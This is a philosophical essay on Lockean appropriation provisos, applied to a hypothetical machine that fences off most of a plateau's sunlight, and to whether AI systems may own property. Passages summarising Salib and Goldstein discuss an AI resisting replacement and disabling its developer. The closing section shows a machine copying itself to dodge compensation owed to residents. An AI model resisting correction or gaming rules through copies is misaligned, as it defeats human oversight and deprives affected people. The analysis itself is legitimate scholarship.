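The last row of the table compares the taking with a world without the taker. Nozick comes close to this comparison in a footnote, where he says the water-hole case would be different if the owner's special precautions had saved his hole. Without him there would have been no water, so nobody has lost any to him. Suppose that dust would have cut the plateau's yield to 9 units, and that only the machine's cleaning prevents this. Without the machine each person would have 3 units, so a machine that cleans and encloses the plateau and sells nothing leaves them slightly better off. The three could fairly reply that they object only to the fence, and that if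 the machine cleaned the plateau without fencing it, they would have their 10 units.

Fairness to the diligent owner may require a payment for the cleaning, but that does not by itself justify letting the owner keep nearly everything. Comparing the world with the taker to the world without it means counting everything the taker does, not only the taking. A machine that had cured a few diseases could then enclose a great deal before anyone was worse off on balance. Engineers who want to limit a machine's side effects face much the same choice of baseline.

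### Cohen's two farmers

The third and fourth rows come from an objection by Cohen, who imagines a world with two people, A and B, living off land that nobody owns. A gets m bushels of wheat from it and B gets n. Then A takes so much of the land that B can't live off the rest, and offers B a wage of n + p bushels to work for him, where p is zero or more. B has to accept. A is a good organiser, so output rises, and A ends up with m + q, where q is larger than p. B has at least as much wheat as before, so A's taking satisfies Nozick's proviso.

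Cohen then asks what would have happened if B had taken the land. If B is as good an organiser as A, their positions would be reversed, with B getting n + q and A getting m + p. B gets the smaller gain only because A moved first, and perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. If B is the better organiser, both would have had more wheat if B had taken the land, yet A may still keep it. Even if B is the only one who can organise anything, A could fence the land, have B plan all the work for the same wage, and keep the rest of the gain while contributing only the fence. Nozick's proviso gives B no grounds for complaint in any of these cases.

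If B has no talent for organising, B would have gained nothing by taking the land, so B's objection depends instead on who, if anyone, owned the land to begin with. If A and B owned it jointly, B could refuse to let A enclose it and then bargain for a larger share of the extra wheat. Nozick has to assume that the land was "up for grabs", and Cohen complains that he never argues for this assumption.

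This last version matters most for a machine. The three people on the plateau probably couldn't have run its power station, so "we could have done it ourselves" may be a weak objection. But they could have hired the machine to run the whole plateau. If they had paid it 40 units a year, 60 would have remained, or 20 each. They end up with 12 each because the machine could take what it would otherwise have had to bargain for.

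These comparisons are all in bushels or units of power. Cohen mentions but sets aside the fact that B now has to take orders from A. He thinks it extraordinary that people who care so much about liberty leave this out. He also finds Nozick inconsistent about consent. Nozick would not let the state tax a man against his will to pay for health insurance that benefits him, but he lets A take the land against B's will as long as B is no worse off.

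A common reply is that the example is too strange to prove much. Cohen's student Michael Otsuka, quoted in Mises Wire, describes the worry as one individual taking all the land and paying everyone else just enough to leave them no worse off. In a society with many owners, B could look for a better offer. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* makes a similar point against Cohen's related charge that people without property own themselves in name only, calling the case of two people, one of whom owns everything, peculiar. But a first mover could create roughly that situation, so the reply is least reassuring in the cases that cause the most worry. The same article accepts Cohen's argument about the proviso and defends appropriation without a proviso.

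A better reply draws on Cohen's own argument. If people may compare their position with any alternative that it would be arbitrary to ignore, somebody will always have done better under one of them. Almost certainly, then, no economic system could pass a Lockean test, including socialist ones. Cohen concludes that philosophers should stop judging economic systems by such a test and consider other principles. John Rawls's principle, for example, compares the worst-off group under one system with the worst-off group under each alternative, even if the two groups have different members.

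A defender of Nozick can conclude instead that the proviso needs a single baseline, and that open use is the obvious one. A takes the use of the land from B. B never had a right to be the organiser, or to live under the best arrangement anyone could think of, so A need not compensate B for losing those. This seems right for land that really is unowned. But it doesn't show that the land was unowned rather than jointly owned, and if it was jointly owned, 12 units is a poor settlement.

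### The poorest person's complaint

Nozick's belief that markets satisfy the proviso rests on the empirical claim that people who find nothing left to appropriate are still no worse off. He supports this claim with familiar arguments for private property, such as that it puts resources in the hands of those who can use them efficiently, encourages experiment and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. Locke had gone further, writing that a king in America "feeds, lodges, and is clad worse than a day-labourer in England".

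Widerquist and McCall (2017), in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy*, test the claim that private property leaves no one worse off against evidence on small bands of hunter-gatherers, who use land without anyone owning it. They conclude that the claim is probably false. Life in such bands is hard, but they find that the most disadvantaged people in today's capitalist states are worse off, so even Nozick's lenient version of the proviso is not met. In an earlier article, *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, Widerquist and McCall (2015) call this standard "a very low bar" and say that modern states have missed it mostly through neglect. Their conclusion depends partly on how one weighs goods that have no common measure, such as modern medicine and freedom from landlords and bosses. But they are right that anyone who relies on the claim should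 have evidence for it, and Locke had very little.

The proviso protects each person separately, so the comparison is between the poorest people and not between averages. Suppose two of the three people on the plateau gain so much from the machine's power that each has the equivalent of 16 units, while the third can't afford any and makes do with 3.3. The average is still almost 12, but the machine has broken the proviso. Large overall gains, of the kind that Nozick and later David Schmidtz credit to private property, show that owners could easily afford to compensate everyone, but not that any of them have done so.

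Nozick's reply is to blame the government. Without past injustices by states, he says, nobody would find a breach of the proviso more interesting than any other logical possibility. Widerquist and McCall answer that this replaces a claim they have tested with one that nobody can test until someone builds the ideal market. Even if the new claim were true, it would justify property only in that ideal market, not in the present one, where the poor are below the baseline.

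Others could say that the comparison is out of date, because billions of people can't all live by hunting and gathering. If property and government disappeared tomorrow, the result might be a worldwide civil war, and nearly everyone is better off than that. Widerquist and McCall accept that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, but argue that a state would still have to bring as many people as it can up to the hunter-gatherer standard, and the rest as close to it as possible.

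Another defect of the civil-war baseline is that takers can lower it themselves. Once the people on the plateau have come to rely on the machine and sold their panels, they would have no power without it. If the baseline is whatever would happen should the machine withdraw today, then the more others depend on it, the less it has to leave them. A proviso that is supposed to restrain a first mover must use as its baseline how things would have gone without the taking.

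### A machine that makes its own resources

Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes an effective new drug out of common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Sick people may need the drug to stay alive, but the researcher hasn't broken the proviso. He has deprived others of nothing, since they can get the same chemicals as easily as before. Someone who buys his entire supply doesn't break the proviso either, nor does the only surgeon able to perform some operation when she eats food that anyone could have had. Nozick infers that the proviso is not an "end-state principle". It concerns how a taking affects others, not who holds what afterwards. The drug may be just as vital as the water in the last water hole, but others would have drunk that water if its owner had never claimed it.

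Now suppose the machine leaves the sunlight on the plateau alone and works on the rock underneath, which nobody else can use. It gets 1,000 units of power from the rock, while the three people go on drawing their 10 units each. It owes them nothing. It may refuse to sell at any price, even in a winter when they would freeze without its power, because they would have been just as cold if it had left the rock where it was.

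The parallel with the researcher holds only while there is plenty of rock. A machine that takes all of it is more like another of Nozick's characters, who finds a new substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it cures a disease and appropriates the whole supply. At first this makes nobody worse off, since nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might shrink accordingly. By the same reasoning, a patent should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to come up with the invention.

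The claim that nobody else could use a material is always a claim about a certain time. If people would have learned to use the rock in sixty years, a machine that has taken all of it will owe them a good deal by then, while one that has taken one per cent will still owe them nothing. Nozick's example of a limit on the finder is a restriction on bequests, but this would not constrain an owner that never dies, so a machine's holding would itself need an expiry date.

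Somebody would also have to estimate the sixty years until others made the discovery independently. Nozick says that people usually stop trying to invent something once they know it exists, so the independent discovery that would settle the date may never happen. The machine would probably have more relevant information than anyone else, and its principal would gain from a later estimated date.

Cohen describes a stricter proviso that could rule out the researcher's claim directly. It would let people keep what they transform only if nobody else has reason to want it even afterwards. He doesn't defend this proviso, and he grants that the researcher satisfies both Locke's and Nozick's. Under the stricter rule, inventors would lose nearly every useful thing they made as soon as it worked.

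The researcher's defence is limited from the start because it covers only the materials a machine takes, not the land its factory occupies. If the factory stands on one of the Moon's few sunlit ridges, others lose a site they could have used, even if the rock inside the factory was worthless to them. But a machine that avoided such places and took only what nobody else would ever have learned to use could become a million times richer than everyone else put together without owing them anything.

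## Leaving others an equal share, a sufficient amount or usable powers

Several philosophers agree with Nozick that people own themselves and may take unowned things without asking, but think that a taker must do more than avoid making others worse off. They disagree about whether the taker must leave others an equal share of natural resources, enough to live on, or a world in which they can still use their abilities. These views rarely differ about small takings, but they do differ about the plateau, where a machine has enclosed 90 of 100 units of sunlight. After buying some of the machine's power, each of the three residents is as well off as they would have been with 12 units.

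### An equal share, or payment for the excess

On the equal-share reading, each person may take an equal share of natural resources and must pay the others for anything beyond it. Philosophers call supporters of this reading left-libertarians and those closer to Nozick right-libertarians. In *Peter Vallentyne’s Response to “Mack on Locke on Property”*, Vallentyne (2013) writes that the two camps differ only about the proviso, and in practice only about how much compensation a taker owes. He accepts that Locke probably meant something weaker, but thinks Locke was wrong.

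The main argument is that nobody made natural resources, so nobody has a special claim to the benefits they provide. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka (2005), in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, add that productive people may deserve a larger share of what a society produces, because they contributed more to it. They find it much less plausible that talent entitles these people to a larger share of what was there before anyone did anything. If that's right, a machine that can do more with sunlight than anyone else may have a good claim to what its power station adds, but not to extra sunlight.

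Hillel Steiner's version of the proviso, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), lets each person appropriate an equal bundle of raw resources, and anyone who mixes labour with more than that gives up the labour. A more flexible version lets people take as much as they like if they pay everyone else a per-head share of the competitive value of what they take. Michael Otsuka instead asks for "equally advantageous" shares, so someone who would be worse off than others with the same amount, because of a disability for example, has a claim to more.

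If the machine counts as a claimant alongside the three residents, each of the four may hold 25 units. On the strict version, the machine must give back 65 of its 90 units. On the flexible version, it may keep all 90 but must pay for 65. The 10 open units give the residents about 3.3 each, so each is about 21.7 short of an equal share, or 65 in total. Selling them power doesn't settle the debt, because they pay for the power. If one resident has an illness that uses up 10 units before she gets any benefit, then under Otsuka's version she gets 32.5 units and the other three claimants get 22.5 each, so the machine must pay for 67.5. If only the three people count, it must pay for all 90. If copies of the machine also count, each share is smaller.

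Vallentyne treats the debt as ongoing. If a fifth claimant arrives on the plateau, equal shares fall to 20 units and the machine must start paying on 70. Otsuka instead requires that when each generation dies, resources at least as valuable as those it took become unowned again. An owner that never died would never have to give anything up under this rule, so periodic payments suit a machine better.

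Vallentyne also follows the philosopher Eric Roark in applying the proviso to use as well as ownership, since otherwise anyone could poison all the world's water without claiming any of it. The proviso would then cover the rover on the lunar ridge, whose wire keeps visitors away although nobody claims to own the ground.

### What raw sunlight is worth

Eric Mack, a right-libertarian, rejects the idea that "as good" could mean as good as what others have already taken. In Liberty Matters' *John Locke on Property* (2013), he points out that nobody could then take the best piece of land, because what remained would never be as good. The person with the best field can avoid this problem by compensating the others, but that requires a way to price the field.

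Mack (2013), in *Eric Mack's Response to Peter Vallentyne*, doubts that there is a good way to value unimproved resources, that people should share the benefits of nature equally, and that raw nature provides much benefit before somebody works on it. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack*, proposes valuing these resources at the price that rights over them would fetch in a suitable auction or a competitive market. He agrees that their value depends on what people can do with them, which is why a beautiful beach is worth more than an ugly one. He is less sure why the shares should be equal. He finds a limited requirement of equality plausible on reflection and admits that most people don't, but replies that every other proviso needs a justification just as much.

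The proposal about prices works best when there are many bidders. Suppose a unit of raw light is worth 0.8 units of power to the machine, while the residents would pay only 0.2 for light beyond what they already use, because they own few panels. At an auction the machine only has to outbid the residents, so it gets most of the plateau's light for a little over 0.2 per unit. At that price, the payment on 65 units would be about 13 units of power, or 4.3 for each resident. If several similar machines were bidding, the price would rise to nearly 0.8 and the payment to about 52. The residents' compensation would be about four times as large, although neither the light nor their needs had changed. A first mover pays the low price because its rivals haven't arrived yet. Periodic payments would help here too, provided that somebody revalued the light when the rivals arrived.

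Otsuka and Gopal Sreenivasan let markets decide the size of people's shares. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, objects more generally that this makes the content of one person's rights depend on the arbitrary will of others. One could reply that in a large market no single person's wishes move the price very much. But on the plateau, the machine's demand largely determines the price. If its demand for sunlight falls, so does the residents' income, even if the sun shines as brightly as before.

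### Enough for a life of one's own

In *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992), John Simmons offers an alternative to both Nozick's view and equal shares. He argues that the proviso protects each person's fair share, meaning a share that allows an independent life. People with a fair share can make a living and run their own affairs without being at somebody else's mercy, even if others have more.

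Suppose an independent life on the plateau takes 8 units. Each resident has the equivalent of 12, but only 3.3 of them come from light that the machine doesn't control, and it could cut off the rest at any time. A permanent contract that the machine couldn't cancel might make the residents independent, but month-to-month sales at whatever price it chose would not. The simplest remedy is for the machine to reopen 14 units, which would give each resident 8 that it doesn't control and leave it with 76.

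Simmons doesn't give everyone a right to land. Varden objects that this leaves people without land subject to the will of people who have it, which a Lockean theory is supposed to prevent. A natural reply is that hardly anyone in a modern city lives off their own land, and that a worker who can choose among many employers isn't at the mercy of any of them. This seems right about cities, but it does little to answer the objection for people with only one possible supplier.

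The sufficiency reading drops the requirement of independence and requires only that everyone have enough. Locke's own writings offer it some support. *Quality Check*, which draws on his work on vine-growing and interest rates, concludes that "as good" demands resources of equal quality, but that in substance this comes closer to what people need to survive.

Fabian Wendt defends a more generous version in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*. People have projects, such as raising a family or writing a book, and almost every project needs outside resources that the person pursuing it can count on. Wendt takes this to be the best reason for having private property. If so, a system of property is justified only if it lets everyone live as a "project pursuer", which people with too few resources can't do. Those resources can come from appropriation,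 trade or gift.

Wendt applies this test to the whole practice of property rather than to single acts of taking. The machine may therefore have done nothing wrong by enclosing 90 units. If the residents end up with too little, the fault lies in rules that let the machine keep everything unconditionally, and the community could correct this with a tax and a basic income. Wendt also limits the duty to what people can do without defeating the point of having property. If each resident needed 40 units, the proviso could not require meeting that need in full, because doing so would take 120 units and the plateau yields only 100.

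The theory doesn't define how much is enough. If the threshold is 8 units, residents with 12 each have enough, and the machine may hold up to 76 without supplying anyone. If it is 15, the residents have too little, and the machine may hold only 55 without supplying anyone. The amount needed also depends on a person's projects, since a gardener needs less power than a sculptor who works in steel. Wendt could answer that people need enough to live a life with projects in it, not enough for any project they like, and that governments set poverty lines despite the same vagueness. Some cases would still be clear, such as that of someone with 3.3 units, who may have to give up everything except keeping warm.

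It is also unclear why the duty should end at the sufficiency line. *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) argues that Wendt's argument presupposes equal concern for people as project pursuers, and that equal concern supports equal shares unless there is some further reason to depart from them. A defender can reply that property must be justified to people it prevents from living as project pursuers, and that people above the line have no such complaint. But many projects go better with more resources, so this reply works only if the line has some special significance.

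Libertarians have attacked the argument from the other side. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* finds several weaknesses in it and concludes that it fails as it stands. One natural doubt is whether caring about people's projects means providing for them or only leaving them alone. Leaving others alone may well be enough for things that people make from scratch, but the residents of the plateau can reasonably say that a machine that fenced off light they were using has not left them alone.

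### The power to act on the world

Mack's own proviso protects people's "world-interactive powers", their ability to act on things outside themselves. In *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), he argues that self-ownership covers people's talents and energies, and that one can violate it without touching anyone's body. He concludes that owners may not use their property in ways that severely disable other people's world-interactive powers. A resident might have plenty to eat and still be unable to exercise these powers because nothing around her responds to anything she does.

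*The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers, 2021) adapts one of Mack's examples. Whenever Zelda is about to use an object, Adam waves a magic wand that he rightfully owns and the object flies out of her reach. Adam never touches her or takes anything she owns, but he makes her powers useless. Mack objects when Adam encloses each thing Zelda would turn to next, without end, but not when Adam encloses one thing she wanted and she can turn to something else. In a footnote he gives Adam a device that jams every message Zelda sends to people who would be glad to hear from her, which seems to disable her in another way.

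Mack's rule limits what owners may do with their property, much as the ban on stabbing people limits what they may do with their knives. An owner who breaks the rule still keeps title to the property. As with Nozick's proviso, several owners can break the rule together.

Mack presumes that a functioning market satisfies the rule, because it offers people many ways to use their abilities if they are willing to adapt. On his view, someone who trains for an academic career and can't find a post has no complaint and should look for other work. The presumption fails if a monopoly or a cartel closes off those opportunities. So the rule hardly constrains owners in ordinary markets, but it could constrain them much more if a single machine controlled most of what people work with.

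On the plateau, the residents probably have no complaint as long as they can still earn their 12 units by doing something useful. Suppose instead that the machine encloses everything worth working on, hires nobody, and gives each resident 12 units a month. That would satisfy Nozick's proviso and a sufficiency threshold of 8 units, but it would break Mack's rule, because he holds that disabling people's powers is wrong whatever the effect on their welfare.

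Rodgers is sympathetic to this proviso but asks what we should compare people's powers with. In one case, Eve lives in a land so rich that she can feed herself in a few moments a day, until Adam uses his wand to roll unclaimed food away from her and she has to work 60 hours a week. In another land, the fruit and vegetables run away by themselves, so Eve has always worked 60 hours a week, and Adam could help her but doesn't. The world is equally unreceptive to both Eves' efforts, but only the first Eve has a complaint against Adam. Rodgers concludes that the test needs a baseline in nature, namely how receptive the world would be to Eve's efforts at that time if humans had never existed.

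Mack had tried to avoid such a baseline. He asked "How many microchips equal a hectare of rice paddy?" and whether the state of nature in question came before or after the last Ice Age. Rodgers answers that a rough estimate will do, but doesn't say how large a reduction is too large, because a precise threshold, such as 93 per cent of the natural level, would be arbitrary. If the machine stops selling power, each resident's light falls from 10 units to 3.3, which is probably severe enough to count. A fall from 10 to 8 is much harder to judge.

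Rodgers's amendment also weakens the rule in one respect. In another case, a sudden Ice Age leaves Eve on frozen ground where she can do nothing useful. Dozens of spaceships land, and their owners set up a thriving market but all refuse to hire her. Rodgers thinks they haven't violated the proviso, because nature had left her no opportunities for them to take away. By the same reasoning, a machine economy built entirely from rock that nobody else could use would owe the residents no jobs.

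People also dispute whether self-ownership can support such a proviso. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018) argues that it can't justify Mack's constraint on what owners do with their property. Daniel Russell describes a libertarian view on which it can, because the boundaries of the self make owning oneself inseparable from a right to control some things outside one's body. On a narrower view of the self, Zelda still owns herself completely after Adam has sent everything else out of reach. It is strange to care about that kind of ownership, but "self-ownership" may strictly imply nothing more.

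### The plateau under each reading

In the table, the machine is one of four equal claimants. The last column shows how much the machine could enclose if it neither sold power nor paid anyone.

| Reading | Encloses 90 and sells power (12 each) | Encloses 90 and sells nothing (3.3 each) | Most it may enclose without selling or paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse-off, compared with an open plateau | Allowed | Not allowed | 70 |
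| Equal share | Allowed if it pays for 65 | Allowed if it pays for 65 | 25 |
| Equal share, adjusted for one resident's illness | Allowed if it pays for 67.5 | Allowed if it pays for 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Fair share, with independence at 8 | Not allowed unless the supply is secure | Not allowed | 76 |
| Sufficiency, with the line at 8 | Allowed | Not allowed | 76 |
| Sufficiency, with the line at 15 | Not allowed | Not allowed | 55 |
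| Usable powers | Allowed if people can still put their abilities to use | Probably not allowed | No exact figure |

In the last column, a sufficiency line at 8 is looser than Nozick's proviso because it lets the machine take light that people are already using, as long as they keep enough. To restrain a machine more than Nozick's proviso does, the sufficiency test must either set the line above what people had to begin with or be combined with his test.

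### A model in which equal shares do worse

In *Enough and as Good*, Kogelmann and Ogden (2018) ask which rule would make people better off over time, rather than what takers owe others in fairness. Their formal model has two households, A and B, and a fixed amount of unowned land. A household claims land by investing in it. In the first period, A can do this at no cost, while B can't afford to do it at all (or, on another interpretation, hasn't been born yet). In each later period, the advantage stays with the same household with some probability and otherwise passes to the other.

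Both households want two goods. One, such as apples, always takes the same amount of land and labour to produce. The other, such as wheat, gets easier to produce with each investment in the land. The households can trade goods and land and hire each other at market prices.

Under the looser rule, a household may claim any land still unowned. This rule is even weaker than Nozick's proviso, although Kogelmann and Ogden think the two would have similar results. Under the equal-share rule, neither household may claim more than half.

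With no limit, A claims all the land at once and begins improving it, whereas equal shares leave half the land idle until B can use it. Improvements compound, so if each round of investment raised the wheat yield by a tenth, land that A had improved for twenty rounds would yield about 6.7 times as much as raw land.

Over two periods, which rule is better for B depends on whether B is lucky enough to gain the advantage. If B never gains it, B has no use for the half reserved under the equal-share rule, so B can't lose from the looser rule and may gain by buying improved land. If B does gain the advantage, B gets free but unimproved land under the equal-share rule and must pay for better land under the looser one. B does better under the looser rule if investment improves the land enough or if A's advantage is likely enough to last. Over a long enough period, both households are better off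 under the looser rule whatever these values are, though B may be worse off for some time first.

Kogelmann and Ogden also test a rule that lets A take more than half if it pays B. They find that the looser rule still does better in the long run, because any payment discourages A from improving all the land immediately. They conclude that people who favour equal shares because they want to help the unlucky, or to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, should prefer the looser rule. They don't claim to answer people who think everyone should own a piece of the world, or who object to inequality because it lets some people dominate others.

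A very productive machine might not strengthen the case for the looser rule, even though that rule does best when investment has large effects. The gains reach B through trade, and a machine might not need to trade. In the model, every unit of output takes labour, and the households have limited time and enjoy leisure, so a landowner has a reason to hire the other household. A machine that can run all its own equipment has no such reason. People with nothing to sell could then be unable to afford wheat even if its price fell almost to zero.

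The model also assumes that neither household can set prices alone. Kogelmann and Ogden say that some monopoly power would help the case for equal shares but wouldn't overturn their result unless it prevented all profitable trade. A machine that owned 90 per cent of the light and needed nothing from its neighbours might prevent all such trade. When they let greater wealth make A's advantage last longer, their proof still requires that even a household owning everything have some chance of losing the advantage. If that chance is tiny, B's current members may die before the advantage shifts, because the theorem puts no limit on the wait.

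Unclaimed land in the model produces nothing, but the residents of the plateau were each drawing 10 units from light that nobody owned. The comparison therefore omits their loss of that light.

The argument against payment is also weaker when the taker is very productive. A machine that gains 0.8 units of power from each unit of light and pays 0.2 for it still has a strong reason to enclose the light at once. The residents would receive about 4.3 units each, and no light would be wasted while they waited.

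## Who can take and who must be left enough

Locke assumed that both the takers and the people they had to leave enough for were human. Both assumptions may be wrong on the plateau, where three people live and a machine has enclosed 90 of the 100 units of sunlight. The enclosed light may belong to the machine's principal rather than to the machine. The machine may also be entitled to a share, in which case its principal could shrink everyone else's share by running more copies of it.

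### The servant's turf and the horse's grass

Locke says in one sentence that a master owns both the turf his servant has cut and "the Grass my Horse has bit". The master owns the turf by contract, because the servant sold him his labour. He owns the grass because he owns the horse, which never had any labour to sell. What a machine takes would go to its principal by either route. A principal who owns the machine is like the horse's owner, and one who rents it from a developer is more like an employer.

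Quiggin (2015), in *Locke's road to serfdom*, asks why most farm labourers have owned no land if farm labour is what gives a title to it. He answers that the title goes to whoever owns the labourers. He points out that Locke's constitution for Carolina proposed "leetmen", a hereditary class of landless workers bound to serve aristocratic landowners. C. B. Macpherson had argued that Locke took masters and servants for granted. Michael Zuckert replies in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) that the main purpose of Locke's chapter on property was to explain the relation between master and servant, and that Locke thought this relation benefited everybody.

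Whichever of them is right, the rule about servants weakens Locke's assurance that no man's labour could appropriate everything, because it holds only for a man working alone. A master with ten servants can cut about eleven times as much turf as he could alone, and a principal might use a million machines to take far more.

A principal who only tells a machine to make money, and later learns that it has fenced a plateau, contributes more than the horse's owner in Locke's example, who only puts the animal out to graze and still owns the grass it eats. One might object that the principal has not laboured on the plateau in any sense. *John Locke's Theory of Property* describes labour in Locke as a creative and purposeful act that extends a person's personality to physical things, and the purpose here seems to be mostly the machine's. But this objection would apply even more strongly to the horse's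 owner.

If a principal gets what the machine takes, the principal should also be responsible for the taking under the proviso. This helps with the earlier case of nine machines that enclose 10 units each, where it was unclear whether only the last two should compensate the residents. If all nine work for one company, the company has taken 90 units and owes whatever a single taker of 90 would owe.

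### Machines that nobody owns

Some machines may lose their principals. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) imagines a company, Parent, whose software has a general instruction to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the software sets up a business and sells a medical diagnostic tool. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created without instructions. Fagan would give the new business to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which a new thing belongs to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected with, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If Parent couldn't keep what its software produced, it would invest less in the software. *Artificial Creations* (2020) also favours the developer, or a company that acquires ownership from the developer, partly so that somebody is fully liable for misuse.

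The argument about investment works better for diagnostic tools than for sunlight. Parent's spending helped create the tools, but the light would have reached the plateau anyway. Accession can show that any title the software obtained belongs to Parent, but whether the software obtained one still depends on the proviso.

Accession can't settle who owns a machine that nobody can trace to its maker. The maker may have lost it, or may have hidden the connection to avoid tax or liability. If the machine sits on one firm's private servers, Fagan would probably give it to that firm. If it runs on a public cloud, he would give it to whoever first gains access and takes control, much as a hunter keeps a wild animal he has caught. Where capture would cost more than the machine is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

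Under that rule, the machine is an unowned resource, and capturing it is an original appropriation. Suppose a machine without a principal has fenced the 90 units. If its captor also gets the light, whoever logs in first gains nine tenths of the plateau, and that will probably be another machine. It seems better to let the captor keep the machine but treat the light as still unowned, because a machine that couldn't own the light has no title to pass on. The captor could then claim only as much light as the proviso allows.

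Until someone captures the machine, its fence keeps the residents out and they have nobody to ask for compensation. A company that wanted to keep rivals off a lunar ridge could exploit this by sending a machine there and erasing the records. Fagan similarly worries that owners might cut their visible ties to a profitable machine and secretly collect its earnings. One remedy would be to let anyone remove a barrier that no one takes responsibility for.

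### Property rights for AI systems

Some writers would let AI systems own things in their own name. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this would make violent conflict between humans and AI systems less likely. Under present law, an advanced system would be its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, the developer gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the system gains by resisting. In their model, each side's best move is to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

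A treaty wouldn't solve this problem, because after a betrayal nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI system computing power in return for a cure for one type of cancer. Salib and Goldstein argue that the prospect of many such deals is worth more to both sides than a victory that would end such trade. AI systems would need property rights to keep what they earned.

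This argument supports letting AI systems trade, but it gives little support to original appropriation and may even count against it. If the machine on the plateau can't claim unowned light, it has to deal with people who can, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Once it has claimed the light, it may need nothing from them. But a system that was free to claim an asteroid would have less reason to fight over what people already own. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much is left to claim.

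Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for a long time. Even a system that did everything better than people would gain by concentrating on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. This holds only while the system's time is scarce. If it can start another copy of itself, it will hire a person only when the person costs less than the copy.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that AI systems with property of their own would have a reason to leave human property alone, even if nobody wanted human labour. Assadi observes that 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize the property of Alaskans, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They don't, mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. AI systems would have the same reason not to seize human property. In the AXRP podcast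 episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Daniel Filan, objects that they might expropriate only those who no longer produce anything. Assadi answers that each generation of AI systems can expect to become obsolete too, so it would be setting a precedent against itself. He accepts that the argument fails if one system outgrows all the others, since it would have nobody to reassure.

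Assadi would give these rights only to systems with lasting goals, which could then own land as well as shares and bonds. But a rule that secures all existing property protects the machine's 90 units as firmly as the residents' solar panels. The first division of unowned things then matters more, because nobody may undo it later. A proviso that everyone knew about from the start would fit Assadi's scheme, since an owner who gives something up under a known condition has not been expropriated. Introducing one after machines had claimed everything would look much more like the seizure of Alaska.

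### Whether a taker must own itself

An older objection to machines as takers starts from Locke's claim that the labourer's title rests on self-ownership. A machine that belongs to a company doesn't own itself, so the company owns the machine's labour and whatever that labour gives a title to. On this view, a machine could appropriate something for itself only if nobody owned the machine. Assadi's proposal would meet that condition for AI systems with rights, since people could own land, companies and data centres but not those systems.

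One could reply that companies hold property even though shareholders own them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, adds that the law treats temples in India and a river in New Zealand as legal persons. Roman law let slaves, who were themselves property, run businesses with a fund called the *peculium*. A legislature could therefore let machines hold property without deciding whether they own themselves. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could do this but that none should for now, because developers could use an artificial person with no assets to avoid liability. One alternative he lists would let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name.

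The comparison with companies is convincing for trade, where the seller has agreed to deal with the machine. But a first taking binds people who never agreed to it, and a law in one country doesn't explain why people in another should accept the taking. Of the justifications that Widerquist found in Locke's chapter, self-ownership and the need to eat don't fit an ordinary machine, and it is doubtful that a machine deserves a reward for its effort. The other two fit well, because a machine's work can add nearly all the value of what it takes and can leave more for others. But they would justify the principal's owning the light just as well.

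### People who come later

A party can take resources without being one of those for whom takers must leave enough. Salib and Goldstein don't base their proposal on AI systems being conscious, so a system could own a power station under it even if nobody had a duty to leave any resources for the system. Conversely, an infant can't fence a field, but people who do must still leave enough for the infant.

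Whoever takes unowned resources may also have to leave enough for people who don't exist yet. Locke says that the first farmers left "more than the yet unprovided could use", which most naturally means people without land but could include later arrivals. He also says that the world of his day had enough land for twice its inhabitants, which would allow the population to grow, but not without limit.

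How much a taker can leave for later generations depends on the resource. A machine that uses today's sunlight takes none of tomorrow's, so if its claim lapses, people born in 2090 can have as much light as people have now. Ice taken from a lunar crater isn't replaced. If the crater holds 3,000 tonnes, three people could use 1,000 tonnes each, but a hundred generations of three people could use only 10 tonnes each. With no limit on the number of generations, an equal share shrinks towards nothing, and nobody could use the ice. A more sensible rule would let people use it if they left their successors something at least as useful, such as equipment or stored power. This resembles Locke's argument that a farmer who encloses ten acres gives ninety to mankind.

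### A thousand copies

Machines can multiply much faster than human populations, about as fast as somebody can copy a file, provided there is hardware to run the copies on. Suppose the machine on the plateau copies itself until there are 1,000 machines alongside the three residents, and every machine has a claim to an equal share.

Before the copying, the residents were jointly entitled to 75 of the 100 units. Now there are 1,003 claimants, each entitled to about 0.1 units, and the residents' joint share is about 0.3 units. The machines are entitled to the other 99.7 units, so they owe nothing for the 90 they have enclosed. The residents, who still use the 10 open units, would owe the machines for about 9.7 of them.

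The machine can escape its debt by adding 26 copies, far fewer than 1,000. With 27 machines and three people, nine tenths of the claimants are machines, so their share is exactly 90 units. The machine then no longer owes compensation for 65 units, even if the copies do no work. At a rate of 0.2 units of power for each unit of light, it saves 13 units of power, so adding the copies is worthwhile as long as each idle copy uses less than half a unit of power.

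The sufficiency reading is less sensitive to the number of claimants. If each resident needs 8 units, 76 remain for the 1,000 machines, or 0.076 units each. If each machine needed more than that, no division would give everyone enough. Copying could also distort the worse-off reading by lowering the baseline. If 1,000 machines had shared the open plateau equally with the residents, each resident would have had only about 0.1 units, so the machines could enclose almost all of it without leaving anyone worse off than that. A baseline that left out the taker's own copies would prevent this.

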